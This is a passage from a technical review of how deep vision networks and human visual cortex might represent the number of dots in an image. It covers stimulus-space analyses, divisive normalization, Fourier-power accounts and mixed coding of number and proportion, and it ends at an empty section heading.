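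The convex hull is harder to place because the three axes do not determine its area. When dots are placed at random in a circle, the hull covers on average about 31% of the field with 7 dots and 67% with 28. Over this range, with spacing held constant by adjusting field area, hull area grows slightly more than in proportion to number. Its direction is therefore roughly (1.04, 0, ½), which is 26° from number and 19° from field area. A unit whose response tracked hull area would have a number weight about twice its spacing weight, and the analysis would list field area as its nearest feature.

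Spacing has no clear meaning in some pictures. When a picture has a single dot, changing the spacing changes only the region where the dot could have appeared.

### Field area multiplied by density

The hardest case for any method based on images is a response that combines two cues so as to give number exactly. In the stimulus space, the directions of field area and density add up to the direction of number:

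(½, 0, ½) + (½, 0, −½) = (1, 0, 0)

Suppose a unit gives weight *p* to log field area and weight *q* to log density. Its response is then:

½(*p* + *q*) log number + ½(*p* − *q*) log spacing

If *p* and *q* are equal, spacing has no weight, and the unit responds as if it received number directly. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.7, the weights are 0.85 for number and 0.15 for spacing, which puts the unit's direction about 10° from the number axis. One researcher might describe this unit as driven by number with a slight bias towards wide spacing, and another as combining field area and density but giving density too little weight. Both descriptions predict the same response to every picture in the space.

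The same applies to the 19 people who judged widely spaced arrays as more numerous. DeWind takes the experiment as strong evidence that number exists as an internal magnitude and is not merely derived from other features. The results count against theories that most people use a single cue, such as total area. But they cannot rule out that people derive number from two cues, and the dissertation itself says that the model was not designed to test whether a dedicated number system exists.

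In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) asked people to estimate the number of dots in arrays where no single visual property was informative about number. Visual properties still influenced the estimates. One could conclude from this that people work out number from other visual cues. On that view, a unit that combines field area and density also codes cues, and "number" is only the researcher's name for the result.

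Defenders of a number sense could reply that perception always computes one thing from another. A unit that responds equally to every picture with 16 dots, whatever their size and spacing, behaves as a number detector should, however it computes its response. This reply is stronger for artificial networks, because every unit beyond the first layer is a function of other units. Showing that a unit combines inputs therefore proves nothing unless those inputs follow cues such as density.

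The two accounts differ when the density within a picture is not uniform. Suppose 16 dots form two clusters of 8, each filling a circle of radius 1, with the centres 10 apart. The density within each cluster is about 2.5 dots per unit of area, and the outline around both clusters encloses about 23 units of area. A unit that multiplied these two quantities would respond as if there were about 59 dots, while a unit that tracked only the number of dots would respond as it does to any other 16.

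Researchers can also compare a unit's responses to pictures that have the same number, size and spacing but differ in where the dots fall. A true number unit should respond nearly the same way to all of them, whereas a unit that estimates field area from the outermost dots, and density from the gaps between neighbours, should vary because both estimates depend on the dots' positions. In a network, researchers can also silence the units that feed into the one they are studying. If the unit still responds to number without the inputs that follow density or field area, that response does not depend on those cues.

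What a unit codes therefore depends partly on how we define "code" and partly on the evidence. A unit can reasonably be said to code number, even if its inputs are cues, if its response tracks number across clustered and irregular arrangements as well as uniform ones. If the response tracks number only where density is uniform, the unit is better described as combining cues.

### Units reported to vary with number alone

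DeWind (2019), in *The number sense is an emergent property of a deep convolutional neural network*, used the stimulus space to test an object-recognition network. DeWind reports units whose activity varies with the number of elements in a picture but not with their size or spacing. The network's comparisons of number are also reported to closely follow the performance curves of people and animals, and its overall activity to place numbers in the correct order. DeWind concludes that a sense of number could have "come for free" when animals evolved visual object recognition.

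Chuang, Hubbard and Austerweil (2020), in *The “Fraction Sense” Emerges from a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, describe the network as AlexNet, a widely used early design. They use regression to measure R², the share of variation in each unit's responses that a feature explains. They count a unit as number-selective if R² is above 0.1 for number and below 0.001 for both size and spacing.

This rule is hard to meet for a unit that follows total perimeter. Total perimeter has weights of ¼ on the size axis and ¾ on the number axis, so with equal ranges size explains one-ninth as much of the variation as number. If number explains 10%, size explains about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% limit. The rule also sets an explicit upper limit on the effects of size and spacing, which the analysis of variance used by Nasr and colleagues does not.

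Chuang and colleagues applied the rule to VGG16, a deeper network trained on the same kind of photographs. They used 125 images, one for each combination of five numbers (1 to 5 dots), five sizes and five spacings. They treated the levels as categories so that the regression could detect tuned units as well as units whose responses only rise or fall. In the first convolutional layer, 0.056% of units passed, no more than expected by chance. In the last, 1.53% passed, about 1,500 of 100,352 units. They estimated the chance level by repeating the analysis on 3,000 shuffles of the number labels. The shuffles almost never produced as many selective units in the last layer as the real labels did (p = 0.0003).

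This is good evidence that number, or something that rises with it, affects units in the last layer, but weaker evidence that size and spacing don't. The shuffling changed only the number labels, so it did not test whether units are invariant to size and spacing. The limit of 0.001 is also hard to interpret with so few images. A feature with five levels and no real effect would still explain about 3% of a unit's remaining variation on average, because the dots fall in different places in different pictures. A genuine number unit whose response depended somewhat on dot positions would therefore usually fail to meet this limit.

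If Chuang and colleagues corrected R² for this chance contribution, the limit would instead be quite loose. A unit in which size really explained 2% of the variation would then fall below the limit about a third of the time. With or without the correction, the 1.53% is a poor estimate of how many units are nearly invariant.

### People and networks on the same task

Testolin and colleagues used the stimulus space to compare 40 students with 144 artificial networks. The students saw 300 pairs of arrays, each for a quarter of a second, and chose the one with more dots, averaging 83% correct. Number had by far the largest weight in their choices. Spacing also had a clear effect on average, but the average weight for size did not differ significantly from zero. Size could still have influenced individual students, because opposite biases cancel out in an average. Only 5 of the 40 students showed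 no detectable bias from either size or spacing.

The networks were deep belief networks, a type that learns from unlabelled images by adjusting its weights to reproduce them. They had two hidden layers and no convolutional filters, and they learned only from 65,912 pictures of 5 to 32 dots. Testolin and colleagues varied the number of units to make 12 designs and started each from 12 sets of random weights. They then trained a simple output layer to use the network's activity to report which of two images had more dots. This second stage used correct answers about number but left the rest of the network unchanged.

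They tested the networks after one pass through the unlabelled images ("Young") and after 200 passes ("Mature"). The table gives the average angles between the direction of the choices and the two nearest features.

| Observer | Angle from number | Angle from total perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Young networks | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Mature networks | 4.5° | 16.0° |

Number was the nearest feature for the students and the Mature networks, and total perimeter was the nearest for the Young networks. For the students, the angles give little support to the view of Testolin and colleagues that total perimeter was the strongest non-numerical influence. Total perimeter lies 18.4° from number, closer than any other feature, so it would be the nearest non-numerical feature even for an observer who used number alone. The students were also 18.4° from total perimeter on average,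 so they showed no overall bias towards it.

The Young networks were biased towards total perimeter. The average angles imply that their weights for size and spacing were about 0.22 and 0.18 times their weight for number. In the Mature networks, both ratios had fallen to about 0.05 or 0.06. A response to edges or local contrast could produce the early bias, but so could any other process that makes larger and more widely spaced dots seem more numerous.

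The output layer received the same training at both stages, so Testolin and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes in what the networks had learned from unlabelled images. They compare it with human development between age four and adulthood, when the number weight rises markedly and the weights for size and spacing fall moderately. The similarity is suggestive, but the Mature networks ended up less biased than the adults, at 4.5° from number compared with 10.8° for the adults.

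The output layer was trained on correct answers, which would have pushed it to weight the network's activity in favour of number. The small angle shows that number was easy to read out, but not that it dominates the network's activity, so Testolin and colleagues also examined the last hidden layer of their best design without the output layer. They averaged its activity for each of 27 combinations of number, size and spacing, and measured how much these averages differed between each pair of combinations. They then used a rank correlation, which equals 1 for perfect agreement, to check how well differences in each feature matched differences in activity.

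| Feature | Young network | Mature network |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Total perimeter | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Number | 0.51 | 0.33 |

In the Young network, the layer's activity correlated best with convex hull, which has no axis in the regression on choices. After further learning, number and total perimeter tied for the best match. The correlation with number fell from 0.51 to 0.33 even though the network's choices improved, and number ranked higher only because the correlation with convex hull fell by more. Testolin and colleagues suggest that learning separated the features from one another. A control analysis supports this, as size became easier to read out, while spacing was already easy to read out in the Young network.

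A separate analysis of the same layer arranged images on a flat map by the similarity of the activity they produced. When size and spacing both conflicted with number, images with few dots (7 to 12) and images with many (16 to 28) did not form separate groups in the Young network, but were mostly separate in the Mature one. This is consistent with the lower bias in the Mature networks' choices, but it concerns the layer as a whole. Testolin and colleagues point out that the effect of size and spacing on individual units still needed systematic study.

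## How image contrast and edges could produce a number signal

The first layers of a vision network respond to contrast, the difference in brightness between neighbouring parts of an image. Later layers must calculate any response to number from these contrast responses, and the question is which calculations could do this.

A centre-surround filter is a simple contrast detector. It adds up the brightness in a central area and subtracts the brightness in a ring around it, so its response is zero wherever brightness is uniform. If the filter is much smaller than a dot, it responds only along the dot's edge, and the sum of its responses across the image rises with total perimeter. If it is much larger than a dot, its response depends on how much dot area falls within its centre, and the sum rises with total area. Neither sum tracks number, because that requires a network to weight every dot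 equally, whatever its size or spacing.

### Subtracting total area

Stoianov and Zorzi's 2012 network found one solution by learning to reproduce 51,200 black-and-white images of up to 32 objects, without labels. Lorenzi and colleagues report that some of its units came to respond to number and others to size. The number units were summation units, and each responded to items in only part of the image. Zorzi and Testolin (2018), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, explain that the network adds up the activity of many local filters and corrects the sum with a signal for total area.

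A simplified version shows what such a correction can do. Suppose the local filters respond to edges, so that their sum follows total perimeter, and the correction is a plain subtraction of total area. If *r* is a dot's radius relative to that of a typical dot, each dot contributes:

2π*r* − π*r*²

A dot with half the typical area contributes 91% as much as a typical dot, and one with twice the typical area contributes 83%, so the total follows number fairly well over this range. But a dot with four times the typical area contributes nothing, because its area cancels its edge. A unit that works this way would be nearly invariant to dot size only over a limited range.

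Dividing the square of the total perimeter by 4π times the total area gives exactly the number of dots, whatever their size, provided that all the dots in an image are the same size. If the sizes differ, the result is too low. For an image with 12 dots of radius 2.5 and 3 dots of radius 10, it is 9.6 instead of 15.

Zorzi and Testolin also tested how much of the ability depends on learning. They built a network whose first hidden layer consisted of fixed centre-surround filters and whose second hidden layer began with random weights. An output layer, trained on correct answers, compared the numbers in two images. They measured the network's precision by the Weber fraction, which is smaller when an observer can distinguish closer numbers. The Weber fraction was about 0.35 before the second layer learned from unlabelled images and 0.20 afterward. By a common formula, these values correspond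 to about 79% and 92% correct when comparing 10 dots with 15. Contrast filters followed by random weights therefore provide a usable signal for number, although much of the separation of number from area may have happened in the trained output layer.

### Dividing by neighbouring activity

Joonkoo Park and David Huber proposed a different correction in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*. Their network has a single layer and needs no training. It applies centre-surround filters of six sizes at each point of a 200 × 200 image and sets negative responses to zero. The filters range from small enough to pick out the edge of a dot to large enough to cover most of the array. Each response is then divided by the activity of the units around it, an operation called divisive normalization, which is common in the brain:

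*R*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ² / (1 + Σⱼ *η*ᵢⱼ*D*ⱼ²), with *η*ᵢⱼ = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ / *s*ᵢ)

Here *D*ᵢ is the response of unit *i* before division and *R*ᵢ is its response afterwards. The sum covers units of all six filter sizes, and the weight *η*ᵢⱼ falls as the distance *d*ᵢⱼ between two units grows. The constant *s*ᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood extends and is larger for units with larger filters.

An example shows why division reduces the effect of dot size. Suppose a small dot activates 20 units and a dot with four times its area activates 80, each with a *D* of 1. Suppose also that *η* is 1 between units responding to the same dot and 0 between units responding to different dots. The small dot then contributes 20 × 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.95, and the large one contributes 80 × 1/(1 + 80), or about 0.99.

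| Image | Sum before division | Sum after division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 small dots | 80 | 3.81 |
| 4 large dots | 320 | 3.95 |
| 16 small dots | 320 | 15.24 |

The last two images have the same total area and the same sum before division. After division, the sum for the image with 16 small dots is nearly four times the sum for the other image, because each dot can contribute at most 1, however many units it activates.

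In the full model, the neighbourhoods of different dots overlap. If *η* were ¼ between two nearby small dots in the example, each would contribute only 0.77. Coarse filters partly make up for this loss, because they respond more strongly to a close pair than to two distant dots, while fine filters do the opposite. Adding up the responses across all filter sizes therefore removes most of the effect of spacing.

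Park and Huber tested the model on images of 5 to 20 dots that varied over equal ranges of number, size and spacing. Before division, the summed response followed total area. After division, it rose by 58% of its average value when number doubled, by 6% when size doubled and by 3% when spacing doubled. In DeWind's stimulus space, the response after division is about 7° from number and 12° from total perimeter. It is closer to number than the responses of the students tested by Testolin and colleagues, which were 10.8° from number on average.

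The model also makes several of the errors that people make. Its response is 6% lower for irregular than for regular arrangements and 3% lower when dots are grouped in pairs. It is 5.9% lower for the array of 12 small and 3 large dots than for 15 equal dots. In a separate experiment, people underestimated arrays of mixed sizes by about 5.5%. The model is therefore much closer to human judgement than the ratio of squared perimeter to area, which is 36% too low for this array.

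Park and Huber also reproduced number adaptation by dividing the summed response by a weighted average of recent responses. The response to 10 dots was 29% lower after an image of 20 dots and 27% higher after an image of 5 dots. Changing the size or spacing of the dots in the first image had no such effect. Adaptation that looks specific to number therefore doesn't require a mechanism that counts separate items, because adaptation of a contrast signal that mostly follows number has the same effect.

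The model matches human perception less well when dots are joined. Joining pairs with thin lines lowers its response by only 6%, while people can underestimate the number of dots in such arrays by up to 20%. The model's response also follows number less closely at very high densities. Burr, a referee, asked about this case, and the published reviews of *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* report a test with 90 to 360 tiny dots. Doubling number raised the response by 41% of its average, doubling size by 20% and doubling spacing by 15%. These weights place the response about 31° from number but only 20° from total perimeter, so total perimeter describes it better than number does.

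Dehaene and Changeux's 1993 network used a stronger form of competition, in which the filter that best matched a dot suppressed all the others near it, so each dot counted exactly once. Because the network's output depends only on number, it cannot reproduce the biases that size and spacing cause in people. Division is a weaker form of competition and leaves some of these biases in place.

AlexNet already contains a similar step, as another referee pointed out, and Nasr and colleagues' network has a simple form of it, in which units that receive input from the same patch of the image compete. Such competition can limit the response at each position, but a large dot covers more positions than a small one, so it cannot equalise dots of different sizes as Park and Huber's model does unless a later layer combines the positions. *Role of Lateral Inhibition on Visual Number Sense* reports that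 competition between units, together with random weights, is enough to reproduce the human pattern of more errors when numbers are larger or closer together, although that pattern is weak evidence of invariance.

### Adding up contrast at different scales

A third group of proposals is based on spatial frequency. Any image can be described as a sum of striped patterns of different widths and orientations, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each pattern. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and capture coarse variation in brightness, while narrow stripes have a high frequency and capture fine detail such as sharp edges.

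In 2011 Steven Dakin and colleagues used the response of fine contrast filters as a measure of number, and suggested that the number people perceive is the ratio of this response to that of coarse filters. This would explain why density affects judgements of number in very dense displays. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* (Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues, 2022) summarises and criticises the proposal.

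Their analysis covered dots of only one size, and varying the size causes a problem. The fine response follows total perimeter, so it doubles when the radius of every dot doubles, even if the number of dots stays the same. The ratio also has a problem when dots are far apart, because the fine and coarse responses then both grow in proportion to number, leaving the ratio unchanged. The ratio can rise with number when dots are packed closely, since a coarse filter then responds more to the group than to the separate dots. Paul and colleagues found that neither measure predicted responses in early visual cortex well.

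Their own measure, aggregate Fourier power, adds up contrast over many frequencies. They set the background of an image to 0 and the dots to 1, calculate the Fourier transform *F*, and sum its absolute values:

*E* = Σ |*F*(*u*, *v*)|

The coordinates *u* and *v* give the horizontal and vertical frequency. The strengths of the patterns that make up a dot form a large peak at low frequencies, followed by smaller peaks at higher frequencies. Paul and colleagues stop the sum at the end of the first peak, which they call the first harmonic, and scale the result so that one dot has a value of about 1.

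This sum hardly depends on dot size. If the radius of a dot doubles, the first peak becomes four times as high but covers a quarter of the area in the frequency plane, and the two changes cancel. This depends on summing absolute values, because squared values summed over all frequencies would be proportional to total area.

The sum grows less than proportionally with number because the patterns from randomly placed dots partly cancel one another. On average, *n* equal dots have a combined strength of about 0.89√*n*, which is 3.5 for 16 dots and 11.7 for 175. Paul and colleagues fitted curves in which number is raised to a power of about 0.47, which gives 3.7 and 11.3. Doubling the number of dots therefore raises the sum by about 39%. Changes in spacing have only a slight effect unless the dots nearly touch.

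Park and Huber object that the point at which the sum stops depends on the size and grouping of the dots, which the visual system could not know in advance. Burr called their discussion of Paul and colleagues misleading and not very relevant and asked them to drop it, but they kept it. The mathematics supports Park and Huber's objection. For a sharp-edged disc, the second peak adds about half as much as the first, and later peaks shrink so slowly that the sum never levels off. When the dots are larger, more of these peaks fall below a fixed frequency limit. If that limit is well above the first peak, doubling the radius raises the sum by roughly 40 to 50%, at least as much as doubling the number of dots does. The measure then behaves much like the square root of total perimeter.

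Paul and colleagues accept that the visual system is unlikely to adjust the limit for each image, and say it is unclear why dot size affects responses in early visual cortex so little. They suggest, among other possibilities, that neurons responding to low frequencies suppress responses to the higher harmonics. This would make their account similar to Park and Huber's, because both would need some form of inhibition to stop large dots from counting for more than small ones.

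The sum is also proportional to the difference in brightness between the dots and the background, so 16 dots at half contrast give about the same sum as 4 dots at full contrast. Dividing by the average contrast of the dots corrects for this when they are all equally dark. When contrast varies from dot to dot, the sums for images with the same number of dots spread much more widely, and dividing by the average does not help. People also judge number less accurately in such images.

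### Early visual cortex and number-tuned areas

Paul and colleagues compared number with their contrast measure by scanning 11 people who looked at one to seven dots, with periods of 20 dots in between. The participants did not have to judge number. Five of them saw four types of display, which had constant total area, constant dot size, constant total perimeter or high density. The other six saw only the first two types.

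| | Early visual cortex (V1 to V3) | Number-tuned areas |
|---|---|---|
| Response as number rises | Rises | Peaks at a preferred number |
| Where the best-fitting sites lie | Sites that respond to the part of the view containing the dots | No clear dependence on position |
| Better predictor | Contrast measure | Number |
| Median advantage in variance explained | 0.5 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |

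The rising response was already present in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most visual input. Tuned responses appeared in later areas. Paul and colleagues conclude that the brain first responds to contrast and then converts that response into a response to number.

The change from rising to tuned responses is clear, but the evidence that the first stage follows contrast and the second follows number is much weaker. Both differences in the table were statistically reliable across all the images, but they were very small, and neither was significant in the high-density set. The design made a large difference unlikely. If the contrast measure were exactly number to the power of 0.47, its logarithm would be 0.47 times that of number, and the two models could make identical predictions because each fits its own scaling factor. They differ only where the measure departs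 from that curve. Varying the contrast of the dots would have separated the models far more clearly, but the scanning experiment kept it fixed.

Number predicted the early responses better than perimeter, area, convex hull or any of several measures of density. These features did vary across the images, so this comparison was more informative.

Paul and colleagues then compared their contrast measure with eight published response curves from Stoianov and Zorzi's network and eight from Kim and colleagues' network, which had random weights. The curves correlated better with the contrast measure than with the logarithm of number, but a simple quadratic curve did as well as the contrast measure. This shows that the responses grow more like the square root of number than like its logarithm. The comparison uses only the shape of the curves, which many calculations could produce, so it doesn't show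 that the responses follow contrast. Running both networks on images that vary dot size and contrast would be a better test.

### From rising and falling responses to a peak

None of these mechanisms alone produces a unit that prefers 8 dots to both 4 and 16. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues at KAIST reported units tuned to number in an AlexNet with random weights. Their proposed explanation traces the tuning to units in earlier layers whose responses only rise or only fall with number.

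The next table shows how this works with two invented input units. Each tuned unit takes a weighted sum of the two, subtracts 5 and sets negative totals to zero.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising input | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Falling input | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights 1 (rising) and ½ (falling) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weights ½ (rising) and 1 (falling) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

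The first combination peaks at 8 and the second at 4, although neither input has a peak. The input curves must bend, because a weighted sum of two straight lines is a straight line. If one weight is much larger than the other, the combined response only rises or only falls, and the unit appears to prefer the largest or smallest number shown. Random weights should therefore produce many units with preferences at the ends of the range. Nasr and Nieder found this distribution in their untrained network, and Kim and colleagues had found it earlier in theirs.

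A response can peak at a particular number even when all its inputs rise with number. If one input grows as √*n* and another in proportion to *n*, the combination √*n* − *n*/8 peaks at *n* = 16. This may matter for the brain, because Paul and colleagues found no falling responses in early visual cortex. They found some next to the number-tuned areas, and suggest that these sites are tuned to numbers below one.

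In an abstract in the proceedings of the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Kim's group describes a version of the experiment in which they shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet and showed it 1 to 30 dots in three image sets. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the overall distribution of weights, which training had shaped. That distribution is probably not essential, since many units in Zhang and Wu's network also passed the test for number with purely random weights.

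A more serious limitation is that the three image sets cannot hold every magnitude constant. A weighted sum varies with whatever magnitude its inputs vary with. If the rising and falling inputs in the table varied with total perimeter, the same weights would produce units tuned to perimeter. Kim and colleagues' explanation accounts for the peak in a tuning curve, but invariance to size and spacing has to come from the inputs or from a further correction.

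In the trained network of Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, silencing the summation units in the last three layers changed the tuning very little. This is evidence against the idea that tuning depends on a small set of dedicated summation units, but weaker evidence against Kim and colleagues' explanation. A unit in the final layer can have 19,200 inputs, from 768 filters at 25 positions. Summation units made up 0.9% of the layer below, so silencing them would remove about 170 of those inputs if they were evenly spread. Some of the remaining inputs could still rise or fall with number but not count as summation units because they also respond to shape or position. The tuning may also have begun in earlier layers, where no units were silenced. The two studies also concern different networks, so a trained network may produce its tuning in another way.

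### A confound or the mechanism

Any visual system has to start from contrast, and a contrast signal that rises with number but stays almost the same when size and spacing change would be a good basis for estimating number. Researchers usually treat a magnitude that rises with number as a confound to remove before claiming that a unit responds to number. This makes sense for total area, which an experimenter can easily hold constant or reverse, but less sense for such a contrast signal.

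Paul and colleagues take this second view. They argue that their measure shows how the brain could estimate number, without implying that people perceive Fourier power instead. Some human errors fit this idea, since wider spacing slightly raises both the measure and perceived number, and tight crowding lowers both. But the measure cannot be the whole explanation, because people's estimates hardly change with contrast as long as the dots remain clearly visible.

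The two interpretations predict different responses to images in which contrast and number do not change together. The middle column of the next table shows the responses expected from a unit that only adds up contrast, and the last column shows those expected from a number unit.

| Change to the image | Summed contrast | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the contrast of every dot | Halves | Same |
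| Scramble the positions of the stripes that make up the image | Same | No clear items remain |
| Turn joining bars away so that paired dots separate | Same | Doubles, if a joined pair counts as one |
| Replace circles with stars | Usually falls | Same |

Halving the contrast is the easiest test, but its result is partly predictable. If a network has no biases and no divisive normalization, halving the brightness of white dots on a black background halves every activation in every layer. A number-tuned unit keeps its preferred number, but it may respond to 8 dim dots as it does to 4 or 20 bright ones. A later unit could correct for this by comparing several units, since their relative activity does not change. A network with divisive normalization might also pass the test, so passing would show that a network corrects for contrast, but not that it separates items.

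Scrambled images are more informative because they contain the same stripes at the same strength, but the stripes no longer line up to form dots. Primary visual cortex responds strongly to these images, while the next area, V2, responds only weakly. A network unit that responds equally to 16 dots and to a scrambled version of them is following contrast. Contrast is part of a network's mechanism for number if units in an early layer respond equally to both images, a later number-tuned unit does not, and silencing the early units removes its tuning.

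Turning the bars tests whether a unit responds to the number of separate items or the number of dots. Paul and colleagues found the same Fourier power when the bars joined two dots and when they pointed away from each other, although people see more items when the dots are separate. A unit whose response also differs between the two arrangements must depend on more than summed contrast. The difference need not be large, since people reduce their estimates by at most about 20% when lines join dots in pairs, whereas counting each pair as one item would reduce them by 50%.

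## Separating number from other quantities across many units

A layer can carry number separately from area even if every unit in it responds to both. Take two invented units, where *n* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of dots and *a* is the base-2 logarithm of the area of one dot:

unit 1 = 2*n* + *a*

unit 2 = *n* + 2*a*

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | (2 × unit 1 − unit 2) ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
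| 4 dots of area 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 dots of area 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 dots of area 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 dots of area 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Both units respond more to large dots than to small ones, and unit 2 responds more to 4 large dots than to 16 small ones. With enough images, both would fail the test for number selectivity. But the weighted sum in the last column equals *n* regardless of dot size, and a unit in the next layer could compute it. This arrangement, in which single units mix quantities that can be separated by combining the units' responses, is called mixed coding.

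In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) trained a network to name the number of dots in an image, from 1 to 9. The network had already learned to recognise objects, and its four layers were modelled on successive visual areas of the brain. They balanced the images so that none of total area, dot size, hull area or density consistently predicted number. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on new images of these kinds, but 86% of the units in its top layer responded to the type of image as well as to number. That figure includes units on which image type had only a small detectable effect.

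Number training also replaced most of the units that had been number-selective beforehand. Only 2.9% of those in the top layer kept their preferred number. Silencing the units that kept it did not reduce accuracy, but silencing the rest of the layer reduced it greatly.

How well mixed coding works depends on how differently the units mix the two quantities. Suppose each activation also varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, because the dots fall in different places. The estimate of *n* in the table then has a standard deviation of about 0.75, or three-quarters of a doubling. If the units instead followed 1.1*n* + *a* and *n* + 1.1*a*, a weighted sum could still recover *n*, but it would need much larger weights. These would raise the standard deviation to about 7 doublings, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

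Plotting one unit's activation against the other's shows the difference. For the units in the table, doubling the number of dots moves the activity 2 steps along the first axis and 1 along the second, while doubling the dot area moves it 1 step along the first and 2 along the second. These directions are 37° apart, but for the second pair of units they are only about 5° apart. If the unwanted variation is equal in all directions, a readout that has to ignore area is 1/sin θ times as variable as one that doesn't, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This factor is 1.7 for the first pair and about 10 for the second.

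### Principal angle and overlap

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Yechan Cho, Hyeonsu Lee and colleagues use angles of this kind to compare networks before and after training. The two quantities are the total number of dots and the proportion that are white. The 18,000 test images contain white and black dots in all 495 possible combinations with a total of 1 to 30. Three versions of the images control dot size, total area or the extent of the group.

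A layer's activity is a point in a space with one axis for each unit. To find the directions in which activity varies with number, Cho and colleagues average the activity over all images with the same number of dots, whatever the dots' colours. This gives 30 average points, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which these points differ most. These directions span the number subspace. The researchers find the proportion subspace in the same way, from averages at seven levels of proportion. They keep two directions for each subspace, except in AlexNet, where they keep only one for number.

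The principal angle between the subspaces is:

θ = arccos σ_max(**V**_Nᵀ**V**_P)

The columns of each matrix, **V**_N and **V**_P, are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace. The largest singular value, σ_max, is the highest cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The angle is therefore a worst-case measure. It is 0° if the subspaces share just one direction, even if all their other directions are perpendicular.

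Overlap measures how often images from different conditions produce similar activity. For each combination of white and black dots, Cho and colleagues fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activity within the two subspaces. They then compute the Bhattacharyya coefficient for every pair of combinations and take the average:

BC = exp(−⅛ **d**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**d**) × √(√(|**Σ**₁||**Σ**₂|) / |**Σ**|)

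Here **d** is the difference between the two averages, **Σ**₁ and **Σ**₂ describe the spread around each, and **Σ** is the average of **Σ**₁ and **Σ**₂. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as the distributions separate. In one dimension with equal spreads, the coefficient is 0.61 when the averages are two standard deviations apart and 0.14 when they are four apart.

The two measures can give conflicting results. The directions for number and proportion can be perpendicular and both quantities still be hard to read out, if activity varies so much between images that the conditions overlap.

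### Number and proportion before and after training

Units can be tuned to proportion without training. In *Comparison of visual quantities in untrained neural networks*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported that some single units in a network with random weights respond selectively to proportions, and others to differences between quantities. They attributed both kinds of tuning to random sums of rising and falling responses, much as Kim and colleagues had done for number.

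In the new study too, tests of single units barely distinguish untrained from trained networks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, slightly fewer units pass the test for number selectivity after training on photographs than before, although their tuning becomes sharper. A linear classifier that uses 256 of these units to choose the image with more dots is 84.5% accurate before training and 85.4% accurate afterwards. With the untrained network, accuracy stays at 79.5% or higher when the colours of the dots and background change.

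A difference appears when two quantities conflict. Cho and colleagues trained a linear classifier to choose the image with the higher proportion of white dots, using pairs whose proportions differed by one-sixth. The correct image also has more white dots in a congruent pair but fewer in a conflict pair, such as 6 of 12 against 8 of 24. Karina Hamamouche and Sara Cordes had found that younger children perform near chance on similar conflict pairs and older children do better.

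| AlexNet | Congruent pairs | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Trained on photographs | 78.9% | 60.6% |

The 49.9% on incongruent pairs means that the number of white dots strongly influenced the answers. It does not show that the untrained layer lacks information about proportion, because a classifier that guessed would also score 50% on congruent pairs, and this one scored 27 percentage points higher on them. Training narrowed the gap to 18 points, so the number of white dots still influenced the answers, but less.

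Cho and colleagues measured the angle and overlap in 12 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. Training increased the angle, reduced the overlap and improved accuracy on conflict pairs in all 12. The table shows six of the networks before and after training.

| Network | Principal angle | Overlap | Accuracy on conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.8° → 31.6° | 0.282 → 0.083 | 49.9% → 60.6% |
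| ResNet-50 | 0.4° → 24.9° | 0.694 → 0.109 | 49.9% → 82.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.4° → 11.7° | 0.534 → 0.181 | 55.0% → 78.8% |
| PoolFormer-S24 | 1.7° → 39.8° | 0.352 → 0.111 | 60.6% → 74.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.8° → 20.6° | 0.187 → 0.073 | 61.9% → 95.0% |
| UniCL Swin-T | 18.1° → 18.8° | 0.245 → 0.146 | 58.8% → 61.3% |

The agreement across such different designs is good evidence that training usually separates the two quantities. But ten of the 12 designs are represented by a single network, so the small changes for UniCL Swin-T could be chance. The separation is also far from complete. Two unrelated directions in AlexNet's layer of 43,264 units would almost always be within 1° of perpendicular, and 31.6° is far below that. A larger angle also does not reliably go with better judgements, since ViT-B/16 has the highest accuracy on conflict pairs and one of the smaller angles.

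The conflict affected judgements of proportion much more than judgements of number. When the task was to choose the image with one more dot, the untrained AlexNet scored 57.4% if proportion agreed with number and 58.4% if it conflicted. The two scores were within 7 points of each other in 11 of the 12 untrained networks, although several were so close to 50% that interference would have been hard to detect. The exception was EfficientNet-B0. Before training, it scored 73% when proportion agreed with number and 32% when it conflicted, and after training it scored 76% in both cases.

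A transfer test gives more direct evidence about number. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to compare numbers in images with mostly black dots and tested it on images with mostly white dots, then did the reverse. Average accuracy was 85.8% for the untrained AlexNet and 92.0% for the trained one. A classifier can evidently read number from even the untrained layer, with its angle of only 5.8°, despite a large change in colour.

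### Editing the angle and the overlap

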